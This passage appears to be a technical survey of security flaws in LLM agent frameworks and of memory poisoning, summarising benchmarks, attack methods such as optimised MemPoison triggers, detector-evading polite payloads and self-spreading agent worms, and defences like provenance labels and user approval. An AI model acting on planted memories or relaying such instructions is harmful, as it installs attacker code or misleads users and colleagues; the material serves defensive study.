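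Failing open has practical advantages. A developer without Docker can still try out an agent, and a long-running job can continue after a brief fault. Failing closed can also break working programs. For example, LangGraph's strict mode may block an application's own data types until the developer approves them, which could make a run saved months ago impossible to resume.

Still, an attacker may be able to cause the failure. In LangGraph's JSON flaw, a single character could turn off the safer format. An attacker usually can't stop Docker on someone else's server, but an injected instruction can stay on a web page until Docker goes down. Warnings offer little protection in either case, because agents often run unattended and the log may not be read until after the attack.

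An agent that handles untrusted text should fail closed unless a developer decides otherwise. CrewAI's new path checks work this way. They are on by default, and the setting that disables them has "unsafe" in its name, so a developer who finds them inconvenient has to choose the weaker protection knowingly.

### How common each kind of flaw is

Attackers can exploit most known flaws in AI software without going through a language model. For *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components. Five researchers read the records and found 41 (1.4%) that an attacker could exploit only through a model's output or decisions. An earlier collection cited in the paper had 11 such vulnerabilities out of 1,229.

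By this definition, Porat's LangGraph chain does not need a model, because the attacker sends a request directly to the application. Attacking CrewAI's interpreter through prompt injection requires a model to write or run the code.

Of the 41 flaws that depend on a model, 20 involve running code or expressions it has generated. Seven involve database queries it has written, and seven involve the tools it chooses or the inputs it gives them. Four come from displaying its output unsafely, and three from software that misreads the output. One of the first 20 is CVE-2023-29374 in LangChain's LLMMathChain, where prompt injection could make the model produce malicious code that the program then ran.

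Ma and colleagues also identified 75 vulnerabilities in language-model systems that attackers could exploit without using a model. These were mostly familiar problems with file paths, web requests and resource exhaustion. The team excluded the remaining 2,772 vulnerabilities in the same components as unrelated to language models, so comparing 41 with 75 understates how common conventional flaws are. The components also include much more than agent frameworks, so the shares may differ for CrewAI or LangGraph.

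The flaws that depend on a model tend to be more severe. Of the 41 such flaws, 51.2% were critical. The paper's abstract puts this share 15.5 percentage points above that of other flaws in AI systems and 30.3 points above that of conventional software flaws, while its main text gives gaps of 28.8 and 35.1 points. The share is higher in all four comparisons, but each flaw accounts for 2.4 points, so classifying a few differently would change the gaps noticeably.

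These flaws are also hard to repair automatically. Ma and colleagues asked 20 combinations of coding agents and models to write patches. In 16 of them, the agent fixed none of the flaws in at least one category. On average, 72.3% of patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. Newer models may do better, but the task is understandably difficult because a program that exists to run a model's code cannot block all of it.

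### Flaws that attackers have used

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of the two LangGraph flaws in their official entries, MITRE's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025) and the entry for the decoding flaw. But it made both assessments within a day of publication, so they don't cover later attacks. CERT/CC's note on CrewAI mentions no attacks either.

Attackers have repeatedly exploited flaws in Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents in a visual editor. CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited included six Langflow flaws as of its 30 October 2026 update, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). One of them, CVE-2025-3248, has been listed since May 2025. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) explains that a function meant to validate code let anyone who could reach the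 server run code on it without logging in.

The most recent addition, from August 2026, is CVE-2026-9198. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026) describes it as a chain that leads from automatic login to code execution. Automatic login gives every visitor administrator access to Langflow without a password. The setting was on by default in version 1.12.8, despite a warning in a code comment to use it only in development environments.

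Langflow 1.13.0, released on 22 October, turns automatic login off by default. Administrators who don't prepare the existing account for a password before upgrading may lose access. Langflow's documentation warns against reinstalling to get back in, because that can permanently delete a user's work.

CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports attempts to exploit a Langflow flaw that was not in the catalogue. Langflow served profile pictures without requiring a login, because the login page displays them, and an attacker could request other files instead. One of those files held the key used to sign login tokens. With it, an attacker could log in as an administrator and reach the model keys, documents and databases connected to the server.

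CrowdSec, a company that pools attack reports from its users' machines, saw such requests from 275 internet addresses between 19 and 31 August 2026. It could not confirm that any succeeded. Most of the addresses belonged to one Amazon data centre region, so the requests may have come from only a few people. The public advisory was already five months old, which shows that attackers may try to exploit a flaw long after its disclosure. CrowdSec had been looking for the attack only since 3 August, so it could have missed earlier attempts.

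Attacks on Langflow continued through the autumn. In September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were using CVE-2026-0768 to run code without logging in. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) described further attempts in October. At the end of that month IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, published two more critical flaws, both fixed in 1.13.0. Neither was in CISA's catalogue on 30 October, but a public testing toolkit already included a module for one. In November, 18 months after CISA listed CVE-2025-3248, social media posts collected by Intruder described attackers still using it to look for AI providers' keys.

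Langflow is probably an easier target than LangGraph because it is a complete server. Its URL paths are the same on every installation, so an attacker can scan the internet for them. CrowdSec notes that a Langflow server often starts as an internal prototype and later becomes reachable from outside. LangGraph is a library inside other applications, so an attacker would first have to find one that exposes the history search. Attacks on LangGraph are also harder to count for this reason, since a victim might report a breach of its application without mentioning LangGraph.

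Attackers have also exploited software that agents rely on. In September 2026, CISA added flaws in LiteLLM, which connects programs to many model providers, and in the Python web framework Starlette to its list of exploited flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Updating only the agent framework would not necessarily fix these flaws.

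### When a patch is not enough

Updating a framework to fix a flaw doesn't undo earlier attacks. If someone stole Langflow's signing key before the update, the administrator also has to replace the key, or the thief can keep creating valid logins.

Ruflo, formerly called Claude Flow, is an open-source platform that runs groups of agents for the coding tools Codex and Claude Code. Researchers at Noma Security found a flaw, CVE-2026-59726, that let anyone who could reach a vulnerable Ruflo installation run code on it without logging in. It has the maximum severity score of 10. According to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026), an attacker could steal the keys for model providers, read users' conversations and change the agents' memory.

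Noma disclosed the flaw on 30 June 2026, and within 24 hours Ruflo released a fix that locks down the default configuration. The fix does not change the contents of memory, so updated agents can still retrieve and act on any false instruction an attacker has already stored.

SC Media therefore lists three further steps: replacing the keys, rebuilding the containers from a clean image and checking the memory for tampering. The first two are routine, but checking the memory may mean reading thousands of plausible sentences to find one that an attacker wrote. If the memory is kept in a separate database, a rebuilt container will load the false record again. A copy of the memory from before the attack would help only if the operator knows when the attack began.

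## Memory poisoning

An attacker can put a false record into an agent's memory without a flaw like Ruflo's. If the agent saves information automatically, an outsider can word a web page or an email so that the agent saves the false record itself.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) defines memory as a triple (S, W, R). S is the store, which persists across sessions. W is the write function, which turns the agent's current context into an update to the store. R is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. A poisoning attack consists of a planted text, a channel through which it reaches the store, and a target instruction. The write succeeds if the store then contains the target instruction or a paraphrase of it.

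A successful write does no harm by itself. The attacker has to trigger a write, control what the agent writes, and have the entry come up in a later session and change what the agent does. The chance of harm is therefore a product:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

Suppose an attacker wants the web shop's coder to install a malicious package. For the attack to succeed, the researcher has to read the attacker's page, and the crew has to extract the recommendation into memory with the package's name intact. The record then has to be retrieved when the coder gets a suitable task, and the coder's model has to follow it. Published studies measure different parts of this chain, so a 98% success rate in one study can describe a less dangerous attack than a 40% rate in another.

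### Neighbouring attacks

An ordinary prompt injection works only while the planted text is in the model's context, but memory poisoning can keep working after that text is gone, because it needs only one successful write to memory. Some attacks use prompt injection to poison memory. For example, a web page might tell an agent to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication, and the agent could then act on that memory in later sessions.

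Poisoning a document collection means adding a false document to a library that an agent searches, such as a company's manuals. The agent only reads that library, but it writes its own memory, usually after shortening and rewording the text. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack that falls between the two. Its target was the data analysis agent in MetaGPT, a multi-agent framework for software engineering. The agent was given a README file containing code that built a searchable collection of past tasks, and some of the entries presented unsafe habits, such as skipping checks, as proven successes. After the agent ran the code, a few false entries made up a large share of what it retrieved for harmless tasks. The attacker wrote the entries, but the agent stored them and treated them as its own experience. The attack only works on agents that run code they find in documentation.

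A backdoor in a model's weights makes the model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, regardless of what is in its memory. A poisoned memory record can have a similar effect by staying unused until a query contains a phrase the attacker chose. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack. Deleting the record stops the attack, but replacing the model may not.

Memory can also become inaccurate without an attacker. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, studied agents whose own memory updates misrepresent permissions that change over time. For example, an agent might record that it may send invoices but lose the later message withdrawing that permission. They classify this as an internal error, not poisoning, because nobody chose the false content. It can still be a security problem, because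 the agent ends up with authority it should not have.

### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues identify four channels into long-term memory, which differ in what triggers a write and what determines its content. In the explicit instruction channel, a text contains an instruction to store something, and the agent follows it. An attacker can make the instruction conditional, so that it takes effect when the user answers "yes" to an ordinary question.

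A standing policy is a line in the agent's system prompt that tells it to save anything relevant or important. The model selects what to save, so an attacker can plant a false statement by making it look like a useful fact, without including any command. A fabricated account of a successful past task can enter memory the same way. The closest equivalent in CrewAI is its automatic extraction of facts from task outputs.

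An agent also writes to memory when it condenses a long history because the context is nearly full or the session is ending. Summarising models tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can state a false claim several times in different words. The attacker can also influence when the summary happens by supplying a long document that fills the context while the false claim is still in it.

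In the last channel, an agent saves a completed task as a procedure for similar tasks. If an attacker gets one bad step into the original task, the procedure will include it. Some agents then revise their procedures after each use and treat every error-free run as confirmation, so the bad step can become harder to remove as other steps come to depend on it. A poisoned procedure is also more dangerous than a poisoned fact because the agent follows it directly.

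### MPBench: writing and later use

MPBench, the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, has 3,240 attack cases across tasks such as reading files, handling email and running scripts. Planted procedures account for 240 cases, and each of the other five attacks accounts for 600. The team tested two open-source assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, with their default settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, a judge model checked whether the target instruction was in memory. A new session then began with a related request, and the judge checked whether the agent's response reflected the instruction.

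The benchmark reports the rate of later use only for cases in which the write succeeded. Multiplying this rate by the write success rate gives the share of all attempts that worked from start to finish.

| Attack | OpenClaw: written | Used later | Both | Hermes: written | Used later | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
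| Repetition before a summary | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Planted procedure | Not supported | | | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

The difference is clearest for conditional commands. Hermes stored them in about 76% of attempts and OpenClaw in about 68%. Once the commands were stored, the attack succeeded about 93% of the time on Hermes and 14% on OpenClaw, so the complete attack worked in about 70.5% of attempts on Hermes and 9.4% on OpenClaw. Averaged over all attacks, Hermes stored the target about twice as often as OpenClaw, and the complete attack succeeded about eight times as often on Hermes.

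Most of that gap comes from how each agent loads memory. Hermes puts a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so the poisoned entry is always in the model's context. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool, and an entry that no search returns has no effect. The gap in writing to memory arises because Hermes has a broader policy on what to save and condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters. These explanations fit the two designs, but the team did not test them by changing one feature at a time.

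OpenClaw's 5.3% result is only weak evidence that its users are safe. Each test case included only one later request, while a poisoned memory entry may persist through months of real sessions. The benchmark also placed the planted emails, Slack messages and web pages next to the user's request, with an instruction to treat them as untrusted, which a real deployment might not do. It tested only one model, and models differ greatly in what they will store.

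### Getting past selective memory

Early attacks rarely targeted the write function. AgentPoison (2024) optimised trigger phrases so that any query containing one would retrieve a poisoned record, but it assumed that the attacker could write to the database directly. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed that assumption in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* with an attack called MINJA. The attacker sends ordinary queries that lead the agent through a chain of false reasoning, and gradually shortens them until the agent stores the chain as a normal record. Other users of the same memory may then retrieve it.

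Many newer memory systems keep only selected facts and reword them, which disrupts both attacks. The system may discard a meaningless trigger phrase or store it separately from the malicious content. In tests by Wang and colleagues on Mem0, a widely used memory system, AgentPoison succeeded in at most 2% of triggered queries and MINJA in at most 14%. On LangMem, LangChain's memory component, neither attack succeeded in more than 3%.

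Their own attack, MemPoison, gets past selection in three ways. It joins the trigger and the false content in one sentence whose parts depend on each other, so that the extraction step keeps them together. It makes the trigger resemble a name, because models usually copy names unchanged when they reword a text. It also designs the trigger for similarity search, which represents each text as a list of numbers (an embedding) and returns the entries whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

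The attacker searches for a trigger that keeps two quantities small. The first is the average of ‖E(xᵢ) − μ‖², where E(xᵢ) is the embedding of the i-th sentence containing the trigger and μ is the mean of those embeddings. When it is small, these embeddings lie close together, so a query with the trigger retrieves the poisoned record. The second is the average of max(0, δ − ‖E(xᵢ) − cₙ‖), where cₙ is the centre of a cluster of ordinary texts and δ is a chosen safety distance. It is zero when all the trigger sentences' embeddings are at least δ from every cluster centre, so ordinary queries rarely retrieve the record.

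When a query contained the trigger, MemPoison succeeded 91–95% of the time on Mem0 and 77–83% on LangMem, with one poisoned record among 2,000 ordinary ones. Its success rate on Mem0 fell to zero without the sentence that joins the trigger and the content. An attacker still has to get the trigger into a victim's session, for example by hiding it in a document that the victim asks the agent to summarise.

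A further test on Hermes suggests that a model's judgement helps more when it decides what to save than when it later uses what was saved, since it may trust a suspicious statement that is already in memory. When the model itself decided what to save, the attack succeeded in 12% of attempts with Claude Opus 4.6, 71% with GPT-5.4 and 100% with three other models. When a separate memory system wrote to memory and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions, the attack succeeded in 88% of attempts.

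### Ordinary emails and long runs of tasks

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a more limited attacker, who could only send the user an email or a calendar invitation, such as a message claiming that a colleague's address had changed. They tried 16 scenarios on five memory designs and four models, after each agent had processed five simulated working days. The agents stored about 98% of the payloads, because most of these designs save nearly everything that arrives. The agents acted on about 60%, but the paper describes this rate as measured after retrieval, so the share of all attempts may be lower.

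Memory design also affected how often agents followed the poisoned records. ExpeL, an agent that stores past attempts at tasks as examples, did so least often, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think it treated the records as examples to consider rather than as facts. However, a standard prompt injection worked on ExpeL 92% of the time and almost never on most of the other agents, so resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to the other.

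Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tracked the effects of a single planted text over much longer sequences of tasks. Their benchmark has 155 trajectories, each a series of tasks in separate sessions that share one memory. In the main experiment, the attacker adds text to one tool result in the first session and does nothing more. The team tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems and counted a run as affected if the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later task.

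In trajectories that stayed within one field, such as banking, plain payloads affected from 15% of runs (Mem0) to 46% (A-MEM). After another model revised the payloads using feedback from practice runs, the range rose to 30% (Graphiti) to 71% (A-MEM). Graphiti stored the planted text almost every time, but it did relatively well because its searches return short facts about how things are related, which can leave out the instruction.

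| Study | Attacker's access | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Text in a file, message, web page or tool result | Target stored, then reflected in one later response | 5.3% on OpenClaw, 42.7% on Hermes |
| Torres and colleagues | One email or calendar invitation | Payload stored; payload changes a later action | About 98% stored, about 60% acted on |
| Wang and colleagues | Conversation with an agent that shares memory, or planted text | Response to a triggered query follows the payload | 77–95% across three selective memory systems |
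| Yang and colleagues | One addition to one tool result | Attacker's goal achieved in at least one later task | 15–46% of runs; 30–71% with optimised payloads |

Wang and colleagues report the highest rates partly because they count only queries designed to retrieve the record. Yang and colleagues let the agent continue with tasks that may be unrelated to the payload, which is closer to normal use. They also tested tasks from several fields with memories that already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation. Competition from other records made retrieval less likely in all five systems. The attack never reached a later task in Letta, but it still affected 45% of runs with Memora.

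Poisoned entries can also multiply within one agent's memory. If the agent retrieves and follows a planted instruction, the record of that session may contain the instruction again. With optimised payloads, 63% of A-MEM's poisoned retrievals included such a copy, so deleting the original entry would often leave the attack in place. Copies can also pass to other agents that share the store.

### Reports from deployed products

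Dash and colleagues cite three reports of memory poisoning in commercial products. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini that combined prompt injection with a delayed tool call, much like the conditional commands in MPBench. In October 2025, Unit 42 reported on poisoned long-term memory in Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. In February 2026, Microsoft's researchers described "AI recommendation poisoning", the manipulation of assistants' memory for profit.

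Memory poisoning for commercial purposes requires very little from the agent. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) gives the example of a marketing page that makes an assistant store a false memory that its user prefers a certain brand of drink. When the assistant later recommends that brand, nothing looks wrong, so the user has little reason to check its memory.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested how often recent models store invented facts about a user. With an optimised payload hidden in a document, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 memories meant to influence an agent's actions. When a separate memory manager handled retrieval, the complete attack changed the assistant's conversation in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests, depending on the model.

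### Why filters miss plausible facts

Filters for prompt injection look for text that gives orders to a model, so they can miss false facts. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters against their attacks. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model as its detector and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84.44% of the attacks with explicit commands or telltale repetition, but only 42.50% of those that looked like legitimate facts, past successes or procedures. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate from 67.67% to 61.60%.

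A payload's tone alone can determine whether a detector catches it. Torres and colleagues wrote each of their payloads once as an order and once as a polite description. A GPT model running PromptArmor's method caught 85% of the orders and 6% of the descriptions.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, poisoned an agent's memory with ordinary false statements, such as that a user has 15 playlists when the true number is 20. The test system, which Karunanidhi's company develops, has a four-stage filter that catches 83% of indirect prompt injections, but it blocked none of the 360 false statements. Although they made up only 1.2% of the stored records, they reduced the agent's accuracy on questions about past conversations from 85% to 30%. However, the attacker knew in advance which questions the agent would be asked.

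Improving the filter's wording rules would not fix this, because nothing in the sentence shows that the number is wrong. The filter would need to know the right answer, and then the agent would hardly need the memory. A filter that can check trusted records or other sources could still catch false statements that contradict them.

Checking entries one at a time can also miss attacks split over several harmless-looking records. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark with the same name, includes such attacks. In one example, the first record mentions two deployment environments, the second describes the newer one as faster, and the third gives the attacker's address for it. The records are dangerous only when the agent retrieves them together. Consistency checks made when records were written stopped many single-record attacks, but did not reliably stop split attacks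 or records that matter only in a particular situation, such as the end-of-month report.

### Tracking where a memory came from

A record's source may reveal an attack that its text doesn't. The web shop could store each record with a label giving its source, and refuse to let anything from a public web page influence what the coder installs. But the label can be lost when an agent summarises a web page, because the summary looks like the agent's own note. Louck (2026) calls this laundering in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. The software around the model therefore has to label each record when it is stored and carry the label into every summary. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) does this by signing each entry cryptographically and recording which other entries the model derived it from.

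A system can use the labels to rank trusted entries higher in search results, but Karunanidhi found no good setting for this. In the system's original configuration, a trusted record could outrank an untrusted one only if its similarity to the query was at most 0.175 lower. Imitating the wording of the question raised the false statements' similarity by 0.32, so the ranking made no measurable difference. A stronger setting subtracted 0.245 from the scores of untrusted records, and similarity could contribute at most 0.45 to a score. An untrusted record then had to be more similar by about 0.54 (0.245 / 0.45) to come first.

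The stronger setting worked when the agent needed nothing from untrusted sources. In a test where most untrusted records were harmless, it raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded every record containing them, and accuracy fell to 4%. An outright ban has a similar drawback. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) cites an experiment by Cerruti and colleagues in which filtering records by source reduced unauthorised actions but also cut legitimate ones from 93% to 53%.

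### Asking the user

Motwani tested a less drastic rule, under which an agent may store outside facts but needs the user's approval to act on them. Six models each worked 60 sessions as an office assistant that paid invoices and sent reports, with 150 planted items per model. In one condition, the model saw a label on each record but could ignore it. In another, the surrounding software enforced the labels and asked the user to confirm any payment or message that relied on an untrusted record. The simulated user wrongly approved one planted value in ten.

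| Model | Attack success: no defence | Labels only | Enforced | Completed without asking: no defence | Labels only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
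| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

The columns on completed requests come from runs without an attacker, so they show how the defence affects ordinary use. All six models ended at 86% because Motwani's test required the agent to use 15 facts from outside documents over 105 requests, and the system had to ask the user about each fact once, which affected 14% of requests. After that, the system treated the fact as the user's own statement and did not ask again. The number of questions therefore depends on how many new outside facts an agent uses. A researcher agent that reads the web all day would ask far more often than an assistant with twenty regular suppliers.

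Labels without enforcement protected four of the models almost completely, but they made the careful models ask more questions. The system merged records on the same topic and gave the merged record the lowest trust level among them, so a user's answer could become untrusted again. In more than half of its exchanges with the user, Gemini asked for something the user had already supplied. Enforcement avoided this by never merging trusted records with untrusted ones. CrewAI also lets a model combine similar records, so a developer who adds source tags there would need a rule like this.

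How well approval works depends on the person giving it. When the simulated user approved half of the planted values, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time. Real users may do worse, since they may not know the right answer or may check it against the attacker's own email. The conditional commands in MPBench show that an attacker can also exploit a casual "yes". A useful confirmation request has to show the exact value and its source, and the software should send it separately from the agent's conversation.

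Source records also help with cleanup. After each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item. With labels, this removed all the planted records. Without them, 67% to 93% of the saved items remained, because nothing connected the agent's notes to the documents. Motwani did not count how many legitimate records were also removed.

### Narrower rules for writing

The simplest defence is to save less. Dash and colleagues recommend write policies that state exactly what an agent may store, and OpenClaw's lower write rates are consistent with that advice. But a cautious agent also misses information it needs. In Motwani's experiment, GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight legitimate payment accounts that arrived in outside documents. It then lacked the details it needed for 5% of requests, with no attacker and no added defence.

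Torres and colleagues built a stricter gate called AM-Sentry. In its strongest form, one model scores each candidate memory on seven criteria, including its source, whether it gives instructions and whether it could redirect communications. A second model then checks for signs that an injection has manipulated the first. This reduced the share of poisoned emails that entered memory to an average of 15% with three of the models, but with the small Llama 3.1 8B, 77% still got in. Adding a check at retrieval reduced overall attack success to below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama.

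The defence reduced usefulness only slightly in the team's tests. On A-Mem, the strictest settings lowered a score for how closely answers matched the reference by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the attackers did not know about the defence, and the team chose the scoring weights by intuition. An attacker who knew the seven points could write an email to satisfy them.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations that contained no attacks. A model that screened each message before storage blocked 0.4% of messages and increased token use by 1.5%. A model that checked memories at retrieval withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions and increased token use by 3.0%. In a blind review of 50 withheld memories, only two looked suspicious. Accuracy did not fall measurably, but with only five conversations, the test could have missed a drop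 of a few points. A check on each message's source had no downside in this test, but only because every message came from the user, so it had nothing to block.

For the web shop, the easiest useful change is probably to limit who can write to the shared store. The researcher could have read-only access, and the crew could keep the researcher's findings only for the current task. A staff member would approve the few worth keeping longer, such as a choice of library. The crew would sometimes repeat a search, but a sentence from a stranger's page would no longer reach the coder a week later as an established fact.

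## Poisoned memory shared between agents

When each agent has its own memory, the agent that reads a malicious page is also the one that may act on it later. With a shared store, one agent can read the page and another can retrieve the record, perhaps with permissions that the first lacks. An attacker can therefore try to influence the most powerful agent through any agent that writes to the same store.

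### From the researcher to the coder

Suppose an attacker's documentation page recommends a malicious package for reading order files. The web shop's researcher agent can't install anything, so the recommendation does no immediate harm, but the crew saves it as a fact, without the page's address.

When the coder later gets a task about order files, it also receives the record. The coder can write to the repository, so it adds the package to the shop's code. The reviewer should catch this, but it reads the same store and may retrieve the same record, which the code would match. Two agents would then appear to have confirmed the choice, although both relied on the same sentence from a stranger.

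*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes this kind of path through CrewAI's shared memory, based on an analysis of the design rather than a reported incident. In its tests of 20 models, the models tended to correct false facts that conflicted with their own knowledge, while planted preferences persisted. A false claim about Python's standard library might therefore fade, but a claim about which package the shop prefers would probably persist because the model has no knowledge that contradicts it.

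### The weight of a team's own record

A false claim may also become more persuasive once it is in the team's memory. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested this with three agents, one of them malicious, that discussed multiple-choice questions in two rounds and then voted. On earlier questions, the malicious agent helped the team find the right answer but also added a false "correction" that applied only to a later target question. In the simpler of two memory designs, the system saved every discussion that ended in a correct answer and showed all agents the three most similar ones as past successes.

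The table gives results for this design with GPT-5.4 nano. An attack succeeded if it changed the team's correct answer to the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

| Condition | Reasoning problems | Common misconceptions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean memory, attacker states the claim | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| Poisoned memory, attacker absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Poisoned memory, attacker present | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

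In one medical case, an honest agent acknowledged that a drug was dangerous for patients with heart disease, but then followed the saved record and named a different drug as the one to avoid.

The team's apparent endorsement may not explain the whole gap. Honest agents saw the poisoned record, possibly in three copies, before giving their first answer, but saw a direct claim only in the second round. The attacker also knew the target question in advance, which an outsider rarely would.

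A more selective memory system reduced the attack's success rate on the medical questions to 39.5%, largely because it retrieved the poisoned record less often. With the simpler memory system, an agent that audited the discussions afterwards reduced the rate only to 67.2%. The auditor could spot a claim that contradicted a worked calculation more easily than one that required medical knowledge to check.

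### Three ways to share

How far a bad write travels depends on what the agents share.

| Design | Who is exposed after one bad write | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Common message history, as in an AutoGen group chat | Every agent in the conversation, on its next turn | Until the conversation ends or a summary drops the text |
| Common state, as in LangGraph | Every node that reads the altered channel | Until a node overwrites it, though an old snapshot can bring it back |
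| Separate stores with explicit transfer | The writer, and any agent that receives a transfer | As long as any store keeps a copy |

CrewAI's default memory resembles common state, except that it outlasts the run and exposes only the agents whose tasks retrieve the record.

The taxonomy by Tam Nguyen and colleagues includes contamination through AutoGen's group-chat history, through shared scratchpads, and through session state passed from a research agent to an analysis agent and then to a reporting agent. Few experiments have tested these hypotheses directly.

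In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a single model call normally chose the actions of two robots, so its prompt contained everything either robot had observed. When researchers planted an instruction in one robot's observations, the other robot also acted on it in at least 60% of runs. Giving each robot its own model call stopped this spread, although the robots still shared a task list and a memory. The rates are rough because each condition had only five runs, but they support the hypothesis about message history. They also suggest that sharing some state does not always spread an attack.

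Poisoned memory can also spread between agents that keep separate memories. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines personal assistants that have private memories and no direct channel to one another. A compromised assistant can write the attacker's text into a document, which another user's assistant then reads and remembers. Each step can fail, because the text has to persist in an assistant's memory and reappear in the next document it writes.

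Separating agents' memories can also reduce their performance. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compared private and shared memory among agents running on GPT-4o. When the agents formed a mesh, full sharing raised performance on harmless tasks from 81.0% to 97.6%. Across six combinations of agent layout and test scenario, more memory consistently improved security in one, worsened it in two and made no difference in three.

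### Contamination without an attacker

Shared memory can mislead people even when all its users are honest. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that serve several users and apply one person's instructions to another's request. For example, a hospital analyst might ask for the number of patients last year and explain that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. When a colleague later asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent uses the first analyst's definition without saying so.

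The team wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the user who introduced it, and paired each with up to three later tasks that it could affect. Without the convention, the GPT-4o agent completed all of these tasks correctly. The team then ran each pair three times. Two test sets used an agent that queries hospital databases and keeps a shared memory of past questions and code. The third used an assistant in a Slack workspace whose users share one conversation history.

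| Test set | What users shared | Contaminated runs | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III hospital database | Past questions and code | 60% | 41% |
| eICU hospital database | Past questions and code | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | Conversation history | 57% | 6% |

These rates show that an agent often fails to notice when a saved rule no longer applies. They can't be used to estimate how often a real team would have the problem, because the researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and chose related tasks.

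The last column shows the effect of using a model to rewrite each exchange before the system saved it, to remove personal preferences and local definitions. This worked well on conversation. In the hospital memory, for example, the model removed the sentence about rounding costs but left the rounding command in the saved code, where the agent copied it. Conventions that shaped a whole procedure were hardest to remove because no single line contained them.

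On the eICU data, 98% of the failures without cleaning were wrong answers, not error messages, so a user would have had no sign of a problem. The same could happen in the web shop if an employee asks for sales totals without refunds and the coder reuses the resulting function for the accounts.

### Instructions that spread by themselves

An attacker can also write an instruction that tells each agent to pass it on. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested this on three open-source agent frameworks, which they left unnamed while disclosure to the maintainers was under way. The agents had their own files and used shared channels on services such as Slack and Telegram.

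The attacker posts a message containing an instruction in a channel that an agent reads. The message leads the agent to save the instruction in a persistent file, such as a list of pending tasks, which the framework loads into the prompt on a schedule. At the next scheduled turn, the agent posts the instruction to a shared channel, where another agent reads it and saves its own copy. Agents often shorten or reword what they pass on, so Zha and Wang used language models to find wordings that still worked after being summarized.

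The full cycle worked in all three frameworks without any human action after the first message. Each chain infected three agents, and one chain crossed from one framework to another. In another test, an agent with few permissions passed the instruction to one that could run shell commands, which then carried out the attacker's actions. Turning off messaging stopped the spread but left the first agent infected. Turning off file writing prevented lasting infection but not the spread.

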